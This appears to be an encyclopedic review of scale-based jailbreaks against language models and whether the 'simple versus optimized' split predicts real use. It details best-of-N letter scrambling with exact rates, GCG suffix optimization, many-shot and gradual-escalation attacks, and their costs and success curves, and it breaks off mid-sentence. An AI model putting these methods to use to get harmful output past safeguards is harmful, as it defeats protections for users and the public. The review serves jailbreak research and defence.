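# Cheap, scale-based jailbreaks: best-of-N, many-shot and gradual escalation, and whether "simple versus optimized" predicts real use

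## Jailbreaks and the split between simple and optimized attacks

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to produce output its safeguards are meant to prevent. The targets are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These models first learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet, including material on weapons, fraud and malware. This first stage of training does not teach them to withhold any of it.

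Developers add protection afterwards through safety training and outside filters. In safety training, people rate sample answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer, including refusals of harmful requests. An outside filter is usually a classifier, a separate model that reads the user's request or the finished response and blocks it or lets it pass. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes filtering as the most widely used defense in production.

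A chatbot's model can comply with a forbidden request even when a separate filter flags the output. In *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) tried ten forbidden tasks by hand on Google's Gemini chatbot. The model wrote the forbidden text for all ten, but the output for two of them set off a filter. Testing a model without its filters can therefore be a poor guide to the product people use.

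### How researchers test a jailbreak

A test starts from a fixed list of harmful requests. The attack turns each request into a prompt, or into many prompts, and the target model answers them. A judge, which may be a model, a simpler classifier or a person, then decides whether each answer counts as a successful jailbreak. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful test requests on which the attack succeeds. For a single harmful behavior *y*, Mazeika and colleagues define it like this:

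$$\mathrm{ASR}(y,g,f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\,y\big)$$

Here *g* is the attack, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the prompts it produces, and *f*ₜ(*x*ᵢ) is the target model's answer, which is *T* tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). The judge *c* returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

This is an average over prompts, so sending more prompts of the same quality doesn't change it. ASR@N is the share of requests on which at least one of N attempts succeeds. It can rise but not fall as N grows, so an attack with a very low average can still have a very high ASR@N. A success rate therefore means little without the number of attempts per request.

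Two lists of requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, recur in the literature. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced AdvBench, which has 500 harmful instructions and 500 harmful strings that the attacker must make the model reproduce exactly. HarmBench has 510 behaviors, 400 in text and 110 that come with an image. It was designed to standardize testing, because earlier papers had used at least nine different test set-ups. Changing only the length of the target model's answer could shift the success rate by up to 30%.

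### Access, chance and room

With black-box access, a person can send prompts and see only the responses, like any chatbot user. White-box access adds the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, which make it possible to compute gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would shift the output. Outsiders don't have this access to closed commercial models, but everyone has it to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. Some services fall between the two and reveal the probabilities behind each word of the answer.

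The same prompt can get different answers. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software running it picks one using a setting called temperature. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token. At higher temperatures, it picks at random according to the probabilities, and unlikely tokens come up more often as the temperature rises. If a model opens with a refusal 98% of the time, one response in 50 will, on average, begin some other way, and an attacker who keeps resending the prompt will probably see one before long.

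*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how consistently models refuse the same request. It tested 876 harmful requests, with no attack added, on four open-weight models at four temperatures, using five random seeds at each temperature. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got more than one verdict across the twenty runs. The range was 13% to 24% at temperature 1 alone, and still 5% to 12% at temperature 0, probably because of rounding differences in the hardware and some inconsistency in the judge.

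There are reasons to discount these numbers somewhat. Larsen sorted answers into refusals, partial answers and full compliance, so a move from a refusal to a hedged partial answer counts as a change. The instability was also largely in requests whose harm is debatable: 89% of the copyright requests were unstable, and none of the self-harm requests were. The models were small, at 7 to 12 billion parameters. Still, HarmBench assumes temperature 0 for efficiency, and a test run at that setting will miss most of this variation.

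The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once, including earlier conversation. According to Anthropic's post *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), context windows held about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023, roughly the length of a long essay. By April 2024, some models could take in a million tokens or more, the length of several long novels.

### Personas and suffixes

The best-known jailbreaks are pieces of creative writing. A user tells the chatbot to play a character who has no rules, or wraps the request in a story or a pretend experiment. The famous example is "Do Anything Now", or DAN. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites, and in public datasets, between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts averaged 555 tokens, about one and a half times the length of ordinary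 prompts.

The five most effective prompts succeeded 95% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Those models and scores are now out of date, but the way people worked on the prompts is still useful evidence that hand-written prompts can go through a good deal of trial and error. Most of the 803 accounts that contributed shared a jailbreak only once, but 28 kept refining theirs for more than 100 days. After an update to ChatGPT in November 2023, 71% of the prompts succeeded less than 10% of the time. Shen and colleagues then changed 10% of the words in the most effective ones, and the success rate went from 48% back up to 86%.

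Role-play still works on some models. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026), the average rate of harmful compliance on three open-weight models rose from 13.9% for a bare request to 80.2% when the request was surrounded by a persona, a scenario and some closing text. Adding only a persona raised the rate by just 3.7 percentage points, so the effect came from the combination. The models (from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 families) date from 2024, so this result is not evidence about today's strongest commercial systems.

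A computer-generated string of near-gibberish is at the opposite extreme from DAN. Zou and colleagues introduced the standard method for finding one, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). It attaches a suffix to a harmful request, 20 tokens long in their experiments, and improves the suffix step by step. GCG looks for the suffix that makes the model most likely to begin with "Sure, here is" and a restatement of the request, on the theory that a model which has started to comply will continue. It does this by minimizing −log *p*(opening | request + suffix). Testing every possible replacement for every token would take too long, so GCG uses the gradient of that quantity to shortlist 256 promising tokens for each position. It then tries 512 random single-token swaps from the shortlists, calculates the exact value for each, keeps the best and repeats the process from there, for 500 rounds. GCG requires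 white-box access because computing the gradient means working backwards through every layer of the model, which is impossible without the weights.

GCG is the standard example of a gradient-optimized attack, which uses a model's gradients to compute text that makes compliance more likely. An attacker can use it against a closed model by computing this text, a suffix added to the request, on open models and hoping it also works on the closed one. In 2023 this worked on 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 46.9% to GPT-4, but only 2.1% to Claude 2. Those figures count a success if any one of several suffixes worked, so the optimized attack already involves some repetition. One author also did some of the work by hand, rewording the requests where the suffixes had failed on GPT-3.5. This took at most 30 seconds per request and got nearly all of them through.

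More recent results for GCG are weaker. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) ran GCG directly on open-weight models, with GPT-4o as the judge. The attack succeeded on 62.6% of AdvBench requests for a model with half a billion weights and on 4.0% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which has 20 billion. A cruder judge that only looked for stock refusal phrases gave 93.3% on the smaller model. Tan and colleagues attribute the drop to model size. That may be right, but the models also differ in their training, and the search was much smaller than the original one, with 100 candidates per round and 200 rounds.

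### Who uses which

The contrast between DAN and GCG suggests that real attackers use simple, hand-written jailbreaks while researchers study optimized ones. Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own products before others do, published a version of this view in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025). Gradient methods take a lot of computing and typically need full access to the model, which most commercial systems do not give. The team found that basic techniques often worked just as well, and sometimes better, and that hand-made jailbreaks circulate much more widely on online forums than optimized suffixes do. The lesson takes its slogan from an earlier paper, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), which drew on systems such as spam and phishing detectors.

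This is weaker evidence about attackers than it sounds. Red teams know what works for them, not necessarily what attackers use. Forum posts show what people like to share, so they miss anyone who uses an adversarial suffix without posting about it. The claim about researchers is also only partly true, because they evidently study many attacks that compute no gradients. *SoK* (2026), a review of the jailbreak literature, sorts most attacks since 2023 into three large groups: those that rely on human-designed manipulation, those that exploit the model's output probabilities, and those that have another language model write and refine the prompts.

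The split has nonetheless shaped how people classify jailbreaks. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) notes that earlier taxonomies divide attacks into manual and optimized ones, or into black-box and white-box ones. Some of the most effective jailbreaks of the past few years fit neither scheme well.

A best-of-N attack starts with a request that a model refuses, such as one for a phishing email. A short program scrambles a few letters, capitalizes others at random and sends the result. If the model refuses, the program scrambles the original request differently and tries again, up to 10,000 times in the experiments in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024). Random changes produce the version that finally works, without a person writing it or gradients guiding the search. The same text usually fails when the attacker sends it again.

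An attacker can also put the request at the end of a very long prompt, after hundreds of invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) investigated this attack. Anthropic reported that the model still refuses after a handful of exchanges but tends to answer after a large number, up to 256 in its tests. Each exchange is easy to write but has almost no effect on its own, so the attack depends on using many of them.

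A third attacker uses ordinary conversation. Russinovich and colleagues describe a way to produce misinformation in which the user asks about a contested subject, then asks what worried people might say about it, then has the model turn those quotes into an article, and finally asks for an angrier version. Each message looks harmless. Bullwinkel and colleagues class the attack as simple, since it needs only black-box access and no explicit optimization. Yet it differs from DAN, another simple attack, because no single prompt contains the jailbreak and each message builds on what the model has just written.

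These are scale-based attacks, which succeed through more attempts, more examples or more turns rather than a clever prompt. They don't fit neatly into the split between simple and optimized attacks because "simple" covers several properties that happen to coincide in a DAN prompt, which is easy to write, costs almost nothing to run, needs no special access and is easy to share. Best-of-N takes no skill with words, but it takes a program and perhaps thousands of requests. Many-shot needs a large context window and a stock of harmful examples. Gradual escalation needs little except patience and some feel for where a conversation is heading. Even GCG is not hard in every respect, since a suffix that took days to compute would take seconds to paste. Because these properties can occur separately, the split leaves open which of them predicts whether people will use an attack.

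## Best-of-N: repeating a request with random changes

Best-of-N relies more purely on repetition than many-shot prompting or gradual escalation does. Each attempt is independent of the earlier ones, and the attacker doesn't need to work out why the model refuses. Hughes and colleagues sent versions of a request that each combined several random changes, mild enough that a person could still understand the request. They used GPT-4o with HarmBench's grading instructions to judge each reply, and stopped as soon as one was judged harmful or after N attempts.

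Each attempt is independent of the others, so an attacker can send many at once instead of waiting for each refusal. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk* (2026) therefore treats the N attempts as parallel. A guided search can't run its attempts in parallel because it uses earlier results to choose the next prompt. Independent attempts also keep the program simple. Hughes and colleagues published their code after warning other AI developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

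### The random changes

The program changes text in three ways. In each word longer than three letters, it has a 60% chance of shuffling all but the first and last letters. It also has a 60% chance of capitalizing each letter. Finally, it swaps about 6% of characters for a neighbor in the standard computer character code, so "b" becomes "a" or "c". This rate is low because these swaps quickly make a sentence unreadable. After shuffling and capitalization, "Write a poem about autumn" might become "WrITe A peOM aoBUt AuUtMn".

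For models that accept images, the attacker puts the request in writing inside a picture and uses the accompanying text only to tell the model to follow the instructions in the image. The program doesn't scramble the words, but it varies the picture's size and the writing's font, size, thickness, color and position. It also scatters 50 to 80 colored blocks over a black background.

For audio, Hughes and colleagues had people read the requests aloud. The program then changed the speed (from a third to three times the original), the pitch (up or down by as much as 20 semitones) and the volume, and mixed in background speech, noise and music. They discovered best-of-N while testing audio models, which had held up well against any one of these changes alone.

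### Results on the models of 2024

The test used 159 HarmBench requests that ask directly for something harmful. It left out copyright requests and those that come with a supporting text. Each request got up to 10,000 attempts as text and up to 7,200 as an image or a recording, at temperature 1. People then read every reply the judge flagged, because even a judge that is rarely wrong will make mistakes over thousands of replies. A reply counted as a success if it contained information relevant to the harmful request, even if incomplete, though most successful replies went well beyond that.

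With text, best-of-N succeeded on 89% of the requests to GPT-4o and 78% of those to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Hughes and colleagues sent each request once, without changes, the success rate was 0.6% (one request out of 159) for Sonnet and zero for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The table gives their results for the six commercial chatbot models, all of which date from 2024 and are no longer current.

| Model | ASR@100 | ASR@1,000 | ASR@10,000 | Estimated cost for N = 100 |
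|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 64% | 85% | 95% | $3.21 |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 74% | 89% | $8.66 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66% | 85% | 92% | $13.11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 63% | 78% | $13.52 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 42% | 64% | $21.67 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | 30% | 50% | $34.28 |

Most attackers would need far fewer than 10,000 attempts. On the Claude and GPT models, 53% to 71% of the successes came within the first 100 attempts, and the success rate then rose more slowly, along a predictable curve. On the Gemini models, only 22% to 30% of the successes came within the first 100, even though Hughes and colleagues had switched off Google's optional safety filter because they assumed an attacker would do the same.

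On GPT-4o, 100 attempts cost about $9, including the judge. This seems to cover all 159 requests, or around five cents each, but it is probably an underestimate. The estimates rise in exact proportion to N, up to $866 for 10,000 attempts, as they would if Hughes and colleagues had divided the cost of one long run evenly among its rounds. In a real run, the early rounds cost the most because fewer requests have dropped out. Even at several times the estimated price, the attack would cost well under a dollar per request.

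When the target model is cheap, most of the money goes to the judge, which accounted for 95% of the cost for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. An attacker could save a good deal by using a cheaper judge. The estimates cover only the fees for the target and the judge, so they leave out any action a provider might take against an account that sends thousands of garbled questions about weapons.

Images worked less well than text. With 7,200 attempts, the success rate on GPT-4o was 56% for images and 87% for text, and the rate for images on Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 33%. For audio, the rate was 71% on the version of GPT-4o behind ChatGPT's voice mode and 59% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, about 10 points higher than for text on the same Gemini model. A model that resists the attack in one medium may therefore not resist it in another.

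Hughes and colleagues also attacked two systems that use circuit breaking, a training method that disrupts a model's internal processing when it begins to produce something harmful. On a small open-weight Llama 3 model, best-of-N succeeded on 94% of requests without this protection and 52% with it. On Cygnet, a commercial system from the security company Gray Swan that adds further undisclosed defenses, best-of-N succeeded on only 5%. The rate rose to 67% when the attackers gave Cygnet standing instructions, with examples, to answer in the same garbled style as the request. They guessed that garbled answers might get past whatever was checking the output, so the 67% reflects some reasoning about the defense as well as repetition.

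### Why random changes work

Both the spelling of the request and the model's random choices in writing its reply vary between attempts. To separate the two effects, Hughes and colleagues sent each request 500 times without changing it. At temperature 1, some requests succeeded this way, but with 500 altered versions of each, between 3.5 and 22 times as many succeeded on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, 23% of the requests on the list succeeded with alterations and about 7% without. At temperature 0, resending an identical request almost never worked, except on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

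They then kept the changes but set the temperature to 0. After 10,000 attempts with text, the success rate was 0.7 percentage points lower than before on Claude 3 Opus and 27.7 points lower on Gemini 1.5 Pro, the largest drop. Making a model's replies predictable would therefore not have protected most of these systems, because the altered requests supply enough variety by themselves.

If particular changes made requests succeed, an attacker could collect them and skip most of the repetition. Hughes and colleagues looked for such changes and found none. They gave models one list of altered requests that had worked and another of those that had failed, and asked for a description of each, but the descriptions revealed no difference. This test is fairly weak, since a model might miss a real pattern. The audio experiments allowed a more exact comparison, because a few numbers describe each altered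 recording. They showed no significant link between the changes that worked and the content of the request.

The successful prompts were also unreliable. Hughes and colleagues re-sent each one 100 times at temperature 1. On average, the prompts that had broken Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked again 46% of the time, while those for Gemini 1.5 Pro worked 15% of the time. The preprint gives the overall average for text as 20%, 30% and 32% in different places, but the figures for the six models average about 29%. The average was 25% for images and 15% for audio.

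Hughes and colleagues conclude that best-of-N exploits randomness in the system and does not discover reliable jailbreaks. This is true but incomplete, because 46% is still a high rate for a model that complied with only one of the 159 plain requests. A successful scramble evidently does raise the odds of compliance with that request, often by a lot, though success also depends on chance variation in the reply. At temperature 0, most prompts worked either almost every time or hardly ever, which fits this account. Some scrambles had changed the most likely answer from a refusal to compliance, while others had only made compliance less unlikely and still needed luck.

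Requests that take many attempts on one model tend to take many on others. Hughes and colleagues ranked the 159 requests by the number of attempts each took, then compared models' rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was typically between 0.6 and 0.8. When they repeated the attack on GPT-4o-mini with different random seeds, the correlations with the first run were 0.78 and 0.86, so rankings differed only slightly more between models than between runs on the same model. Correlations were lower for the model with circuit breaking, at 0.3 to 0.5, which suggests that this training protects against a different set of requests.

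The number of attempts a request would take was much harder to predict than how requests would rank by difficulty. For the same request, the number often varied by a factor of ten or more between runs. An attacker who wants one particular answer can guess whether it will be relatively easy to get, but not whether it will take 20 attempts or 2,000.

### Stochastic monkeys

A month before the best-of-N paper appeared, *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (Vega, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reported that much less randomness is enough to weaken safety training. The team tested 17 open-weight models on SORRY-Bench, a list of 450 requests in 45 categories of harm, using 25 altered versions of each request. For some versions, they randomly replaced, deleted or inserted characters, at a rate of 5%. For others, they kept the request intact and added a string of random characters at the beginning, at the end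 or somewhere in the middle.

Vega and colleagues ran the main experiment at temperature 0, so any improvement had to come from the altered text. On the Llama 3, Phi 3 and Qwen 2 models, random changes raised the success rate by up to 11 to 21 percentage points. Changing characters throughout the request worked much better than adding a random string, in some cases more than twice as well. GCG also adds a string of near-gibberish, but it chooses that string over hundreds of rounds, and the result works much better than random gibberish in the same place.

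Vega and colleagues suggest that the reason lies in how models split text into tokens. A common word is often a single token, while a misspelled one splits into several unfamiliar ones. The model can usually still work out the meaning, but the token sequence no longer resembles the examples from its safety training. They did not test this hypothesis directly. It would help explain why Hughes and colleagues found nothing special about the changes that succeeded, since almost any misspelling would move the request away from those examples.

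One result from Vega and colleagues seems to contradict the best-of-N paper. When they raised the temperature to 1 and compared 25 altered requests with 25 identical ones, the changes mostly made the attack less successful. Only random deletions helped, and only on Llama 2, Llama 3 and Phi 3. Hughes and colleagues, also at temperature 1, found that altered requests did several times better than identical ones.

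How the two teams counted successes probably explains part of the gap. Hughes and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it produced a single harmful reply. Vega and colleagues used an automatic judge and, to keep its errors from inflating the results, required the share of harmful replies among the 25 to exceed a threshold set separately for each kind of change. This tends to exclude attacks that succeed only once in 25 attempts, and best-of-N relies on such rare successes. Vega and colleagues also tested smaller models with milder changes, and 25 attempts are often too few for a rare success to occur.

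Vega and colleagues also found that larger models in a family were usually harder to break, though the largest Phi 3 model did worse than the smallest. Compressing a model's weights to 4 bits made several models noticeably easier to break. This matters for people who run open-weight models at home, because compressed versions run on cheaper hardware and are a natural choice for them.

### Later models

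Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI released the first of them, o1, in late 2024. The 2025 conference version of the best-of-N paper adds a test on this type of model, and Hughes and colleagues describe the attack as similarly effective there. In an earlier comment on their own post about the work, they reported a success rate of 69.2% against the smaller o1-mini after 3,000 attempts. This was close to the rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and well below that for GPT-4o-mini, which was near 90% at the same point, so reasoning helped somewhat but did not stop the attack. OpenAI's *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested a wider range of attacks and found, compatibly, that giving a model more time to reason made it more robust in many settings, though not all.

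The original attack still works on older open-weight models. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) repeated it on three models from 2024, using the same kinds of text changes and making 100 attempts at each of 100 HarmBench requests. It succeeded on 89% of the requests for Llama-3.1-8B, 92% for Qwen2.5-7B and 62% for Gemma-2-9B. Individual attempts succeeded much less often, at average rates of 11%, 17% and 4% respectively. Nobody can withdraw the copies of these models that people have downloaded, so the original success rates are still a fair guide for them.

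These results are a fair guide only where no other defense is in place. Zhang and colleagues also tested the attack against a published self-check, in which the model assesses the request before deciding whether to answer. With this check, best-of-N succeeded on 3% of requests for the Llama model and on none for the other two.

In another part of the experiment, Zhang and colleagues disguised each request as computer code, using the same text for every attempt, and mistakenly left the temperature at 0. Neither the prompt nor the model's sampling varied, so the 100 attempts were in effect one attempt repeated 100 times. They noticed the problem, raised the temperature to 1 and ran everything again. They recommend that other researchers count the distinct replies to each request. Without this check, a test could make a model look far more resistant to repetition than it is.

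For commercial models of 2026, the closest evidence comes from related attacks. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested six fixed disguises on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, including ciphers, splitting the request into pieces, and a DAN-style persona. Each disguise was tried once on each of 7,826 harmful requests, for a total of 46,956 attempts per model. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed that the reply was harmful. There were 80 successes on Opus 4.8 (0.17% of attempts) and 17 on Fable 5 (0.04%).

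Those rates are at least 25 times lower than the per-attempt rates Zhang and colleagues measured on the open-weight models, although the attacks, requests and judges all differ. Repeated attempts could still succeed, as they did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which refused almost every request at the first attempt but eventually complied with 78% of them. If every request to Opus 4.8 had the same 0.17% chance of success on each attempt, 100 attempts would succeed on about 16% of requests. The true figure for the same average would be lower, because some requests are easier than others and the successes would be concentrated among those. Franco's results make it likely that a best-of-N attack on these models would need many more attempts than it did in 2024, but they don't show how many.

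A second test returned to random search, but it varied the jailbreak technique instead of the letters that best-of-N varies. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled 67 known techniques, such as personas, invented documents, false claims of authority and text encodings. They combined these at random into 1,000 attack templates and ran them on four leading models in July 2026. The requests covered five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological or nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. As in best-of-N, the program did not use failed attempts to guide later ones. The aim was to find reusable templates, and Timm and colleagues called a template universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area.

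The search found 63 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Timm and colleagues estimate that finding one costs about $58 on Grok and $278 on Gemini. This is more than the few dollars that best-of-N cost in 2024, but a universal jailbreak works on most questions in its area until the developer blocks it. A successful best-of-N prompt works for only one request, so the attacker has to pay again for the next.

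The same search found nothing for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, had also resisted it. The effort a random attack takes therefore depends heavily on which company's model the attacker chooses, and someone who fails on one can switch to another. Developers have put the most work into safeguards on weapons and cyberattacks, so Timm and colleagues expect that a model that is weak there is probably weak on other subjects too.

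They also measured how much expert skill improves on random search. Experts put together 500 templates from the same 67 techniques, without tailoring them to any one model. On Grok 4.5, 77% of these were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 2%. The experts mostly succeeded in the areas where random search had done best, but far more often. Like random search, they found no universal jailbreak on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

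## How success grows with the number of attempts

Best-of-N attempts are independent, so for a single request the arithmetic is the same as for rolling a die until it shows a six. Let *p* be the per-attempt success rate, the chance that one attempt on that request succeeds. All N attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ, so the chance of at least one success is

$$\mathrm{ASR@}N = 1-(1-p)^N$$

If *p* is 1%, an attacker has a 63% chance of success within 100 attempts and a 99.3% chance within 500. The chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially, halving with every 69 further attempts.

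The formula also helps explain why the number of attempts needed for the same request varied so much between the runs of Hughes and colleagues. If *p* is 1%, about one run in ten succeeds within the first 10 attempts, and one in ten still has no success after 229. Luck alone can therefore produce a twentyfold difference with the same model and request.

### Why a whole test set takes longer

Over a whole set of requests, the success rate climbs far more slowly. Hughes and colleagues found that on most models it closely followed a power law:

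$$-\log(\mathrm{ASR@}N)\approx a\,N^{-b}$$

Here log is the natural logarithm, and *a* and *b* are numbers fitted to each model. When the success rate is high, the left-hand side is almost equal to the share of requests that the attack has not yet broken. For a single request, an attacker can halve the chance of failure by adding a fixed number of attempts. Under a power law, the attacker has to multiply the number of attempts each time. (Many-shot jailbreaking has a power law too, but it concerns the number of examples in one prompt.)

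In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) report fitted values of the exponent *b* for the text attacks: 0.26 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 0.31 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.49 for GPT-4o-mini. Halving −log(ASR) takes about nine times as many attempts when *b* is 0.31, and about four times as many when it is 0.49.

Failure falls exponentially with repeated attempts for every single request, but the average across requests falls more slowly. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute this to differences in *p* between requests, with a small number of very hard ones slowing the fall in the average failure rate. Safety training can't be the whole reason, because the same slow curve appears when language models get repeated tries at mathematics problems.

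Suppose a test set has four requests, with per-attempt success rates of 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. The average success rate is then 19% after 10 attempts, 43% after 100, 68% after 1,000 and 91% after 10,000. Each tenfold increase in attempts brings one request close to 100% success and substantially raises the success rate of the next. The average therefore rises by about the same amount each time, even though every request follows the exponential formula.

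To produce a power law, a test set needs the right supply of hard requests. Schaeffer and colleagues state the condition in terms of the density *f*(*p*), which describes how common each value of *p* is among the requests:

$$f(p)\approx C\,p^{\,b-1}\ \text{ as } p\to 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad -\log(\mathrm{ASR@}N)\approx C\,\Gamma(b)\,N^{-b}\ \text{ for large } N$$

*C* is a constant, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. In words, the share of requests with a *p* below some small threshold has to shrink in proportion to the threshold raised to the power *b*. If *b* is 0.3, lowering the threshold tenfold only halves the share of requests beneath it, so some requests fall below the threshold however low it is set. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove, under mild assumptions, that a power law with exponent *b* can arise only from a distribution of this shape.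 If no request has a *p* below some minimum above zero, failure across the whole set falls exponentially.

This accounts for the one exception among the text attacks they examined, the small Llama 3 model, where success rose faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that the attack succeeded on every request within the budget, so there were no extremely hard requests to slow the rise in the average. Hughes and colleagues reported a 94% success rate on this model after people had read the replies, so "every request" is presumably the automatic judge's count.

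The reason requests are spread this way is less clear. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that people who build test sets deliberately include a range of difficulty, and that tidy patterns attract more attention from researchers. If they are right, the exponent reflects the list of requests as much as the model, and a different list could give a different exponent.

### Forecasting a large attack from a small test

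A full best-of-N test requires generating and judging up to 1.6 million replies. Hughes and colleagues therefore tried to forecast the final success rate by fitting the power law to the first 1,000 attempts and extending the curve. The forecasts were off by an average of 4.6 percentage points across text, images and audio, and they were consistently too low for the models with the highest final success rates. On some models, such as GPT-4o, success seemed to rise slightly faster than a power law.

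Forecasts from an even smaller test go wrong if they estimate each request's *p* from its share of successes and put that number into the formula for a single request. Many hard requests produce no successes in a small test, so their estimated *p* is zero and the formula predicts they will never succeed. A request with a *p* of 0.1% has a 90% chance of producing no success in 100 attempts, but a 63% chance of producing at least one in 1,000.

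Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, avoid this by estimating the whole distribution of *p* at once. They assume that it has the shape of a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, with two parameters, α and β. A smaller α puts more requests close to zero. A request with no successes then counts as evidence that some values of *p* are small, without forcing any of them to be zero. Averaging the single-request formula over this distribution gives

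$$\mathrm{ASR@}N = 1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)}\;\approx\; 1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

The approximation on the right holds for large N. It is the same power law as before, with α as the exponent.

With α = 0.4 and β = 4, values that Feng and colleagues used in a simulation, the average *p* is α/(α+β), so about 9% of first attempts succeed. The exact formula gives a success rate of 41% after 10 attempts, 74% after 100 and 89% after 1,000. Reaching 99% would take roughly 370,000. If every request had a *p* of 9%, the success rate after 100 attempts would be above 99.9%. The Beta distribution has the same average, but about 30% of its requests have a *p* below 1%, and 12% have one below 0.1%.

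Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 HarmBench requests with three attacks, two target models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B) and two judges. One attack used the random text changes from best-of-N. Another, ADV-LLM, uses a language model trained to write adversarial suffixes, and Jailbreak-R1 uses a reasoning model trained to rewrite the request. They made 100 attempts at each request and used the results to forecast ASR@1000. Their preferred version of the method starts from the failure rate measured after *n* attempts and extends it with the fitted α:

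$$1-\mathrm{ASR@}N\approx(1-\mathrm{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The average error over the twelve combinations was 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12.0 for the obvious method. In a related test, cutting the list to 80 requests raised the average error only from 1.7 to 2.1 points. The formula can also estimate how many attempts an attacker would need for a given success rate. Using 200 attempts per request, it estimated that a 95% success rate would take 466, 382 and 197 attempts in three cases where the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

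The largest error for ASR@1000 was 6 points, for random text changes on GPT-4.1-mini with one of the judges, where the forecast was 82.5% and the true figure was 88.6%. With the other judge, ASR@1000 was 92.6%. Nine of the twelve forecasts were too low and two were too high. Hughes and colleagues' forecasts also tended to be too low. GPT-4.1-mini came out in 2025, after the models in the original best-of-N test, so these figures show that the attack still worked on a later commercial model.

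### How the better attack can change

The ranking of two attacks can reverse as the number of attempts grows. On GPT-4.1-mini, ADV-LLM succeeded more often than random text changes on the first attempt, but the random changes had overtaken it by 15 attempts. After 1,000 attempts, the random changes had succeeded on 93% of requests and ADV-LLM on 75%, according to the same judge.

ADV-LLM's suffix writer had trained against a Llama model. On Llama-3.1-8B, it was still slightly ahead after 1,000 attempts, at 100% to 98%. A likely explanation for the reversal on GPT-4.1-mini is that the learned suffixes carried over well for some requests and hardly at all for others, while random changes gave nearly every request at least a small chance. The formula has the same implication. The attack with the larger α wins eventually, even if its average success rate per attempt is lower. (Feng and colleagues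 remark at one point that a small α means rapid growth, but their own formula implies the opposite.)

This complicates any ranking of simple and optimized attacks. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the trained suffix writer is the better choice for a single attempt, but the program that scrambles letters is better for 1,000. The number of attempts is also an imperfect measure of effort, because scrambling a request takes almost no computation, while running a second language model takes much more. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran, 2026) instead compares four kinds of attack by the computation they use.

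### Whether the growth speeds up

Under both the original power law and the Beta distribution, the exponent stays the same however many attempts the attacker makes. Two groups of results from 2026 challenge this, for different reasons.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, compared repeated sampling of a plain request with repeated sampling after an attacker had added adversarial text to it. They generated the text with GCG or with AutoDAN, which evolves readable jailbreak prompts through repeated mutation and selection. They call this prompt injection, although that term more often refers to instructions hidden in a document or web page. Without the added text, failures declined as a power law. With it, they declined faster:

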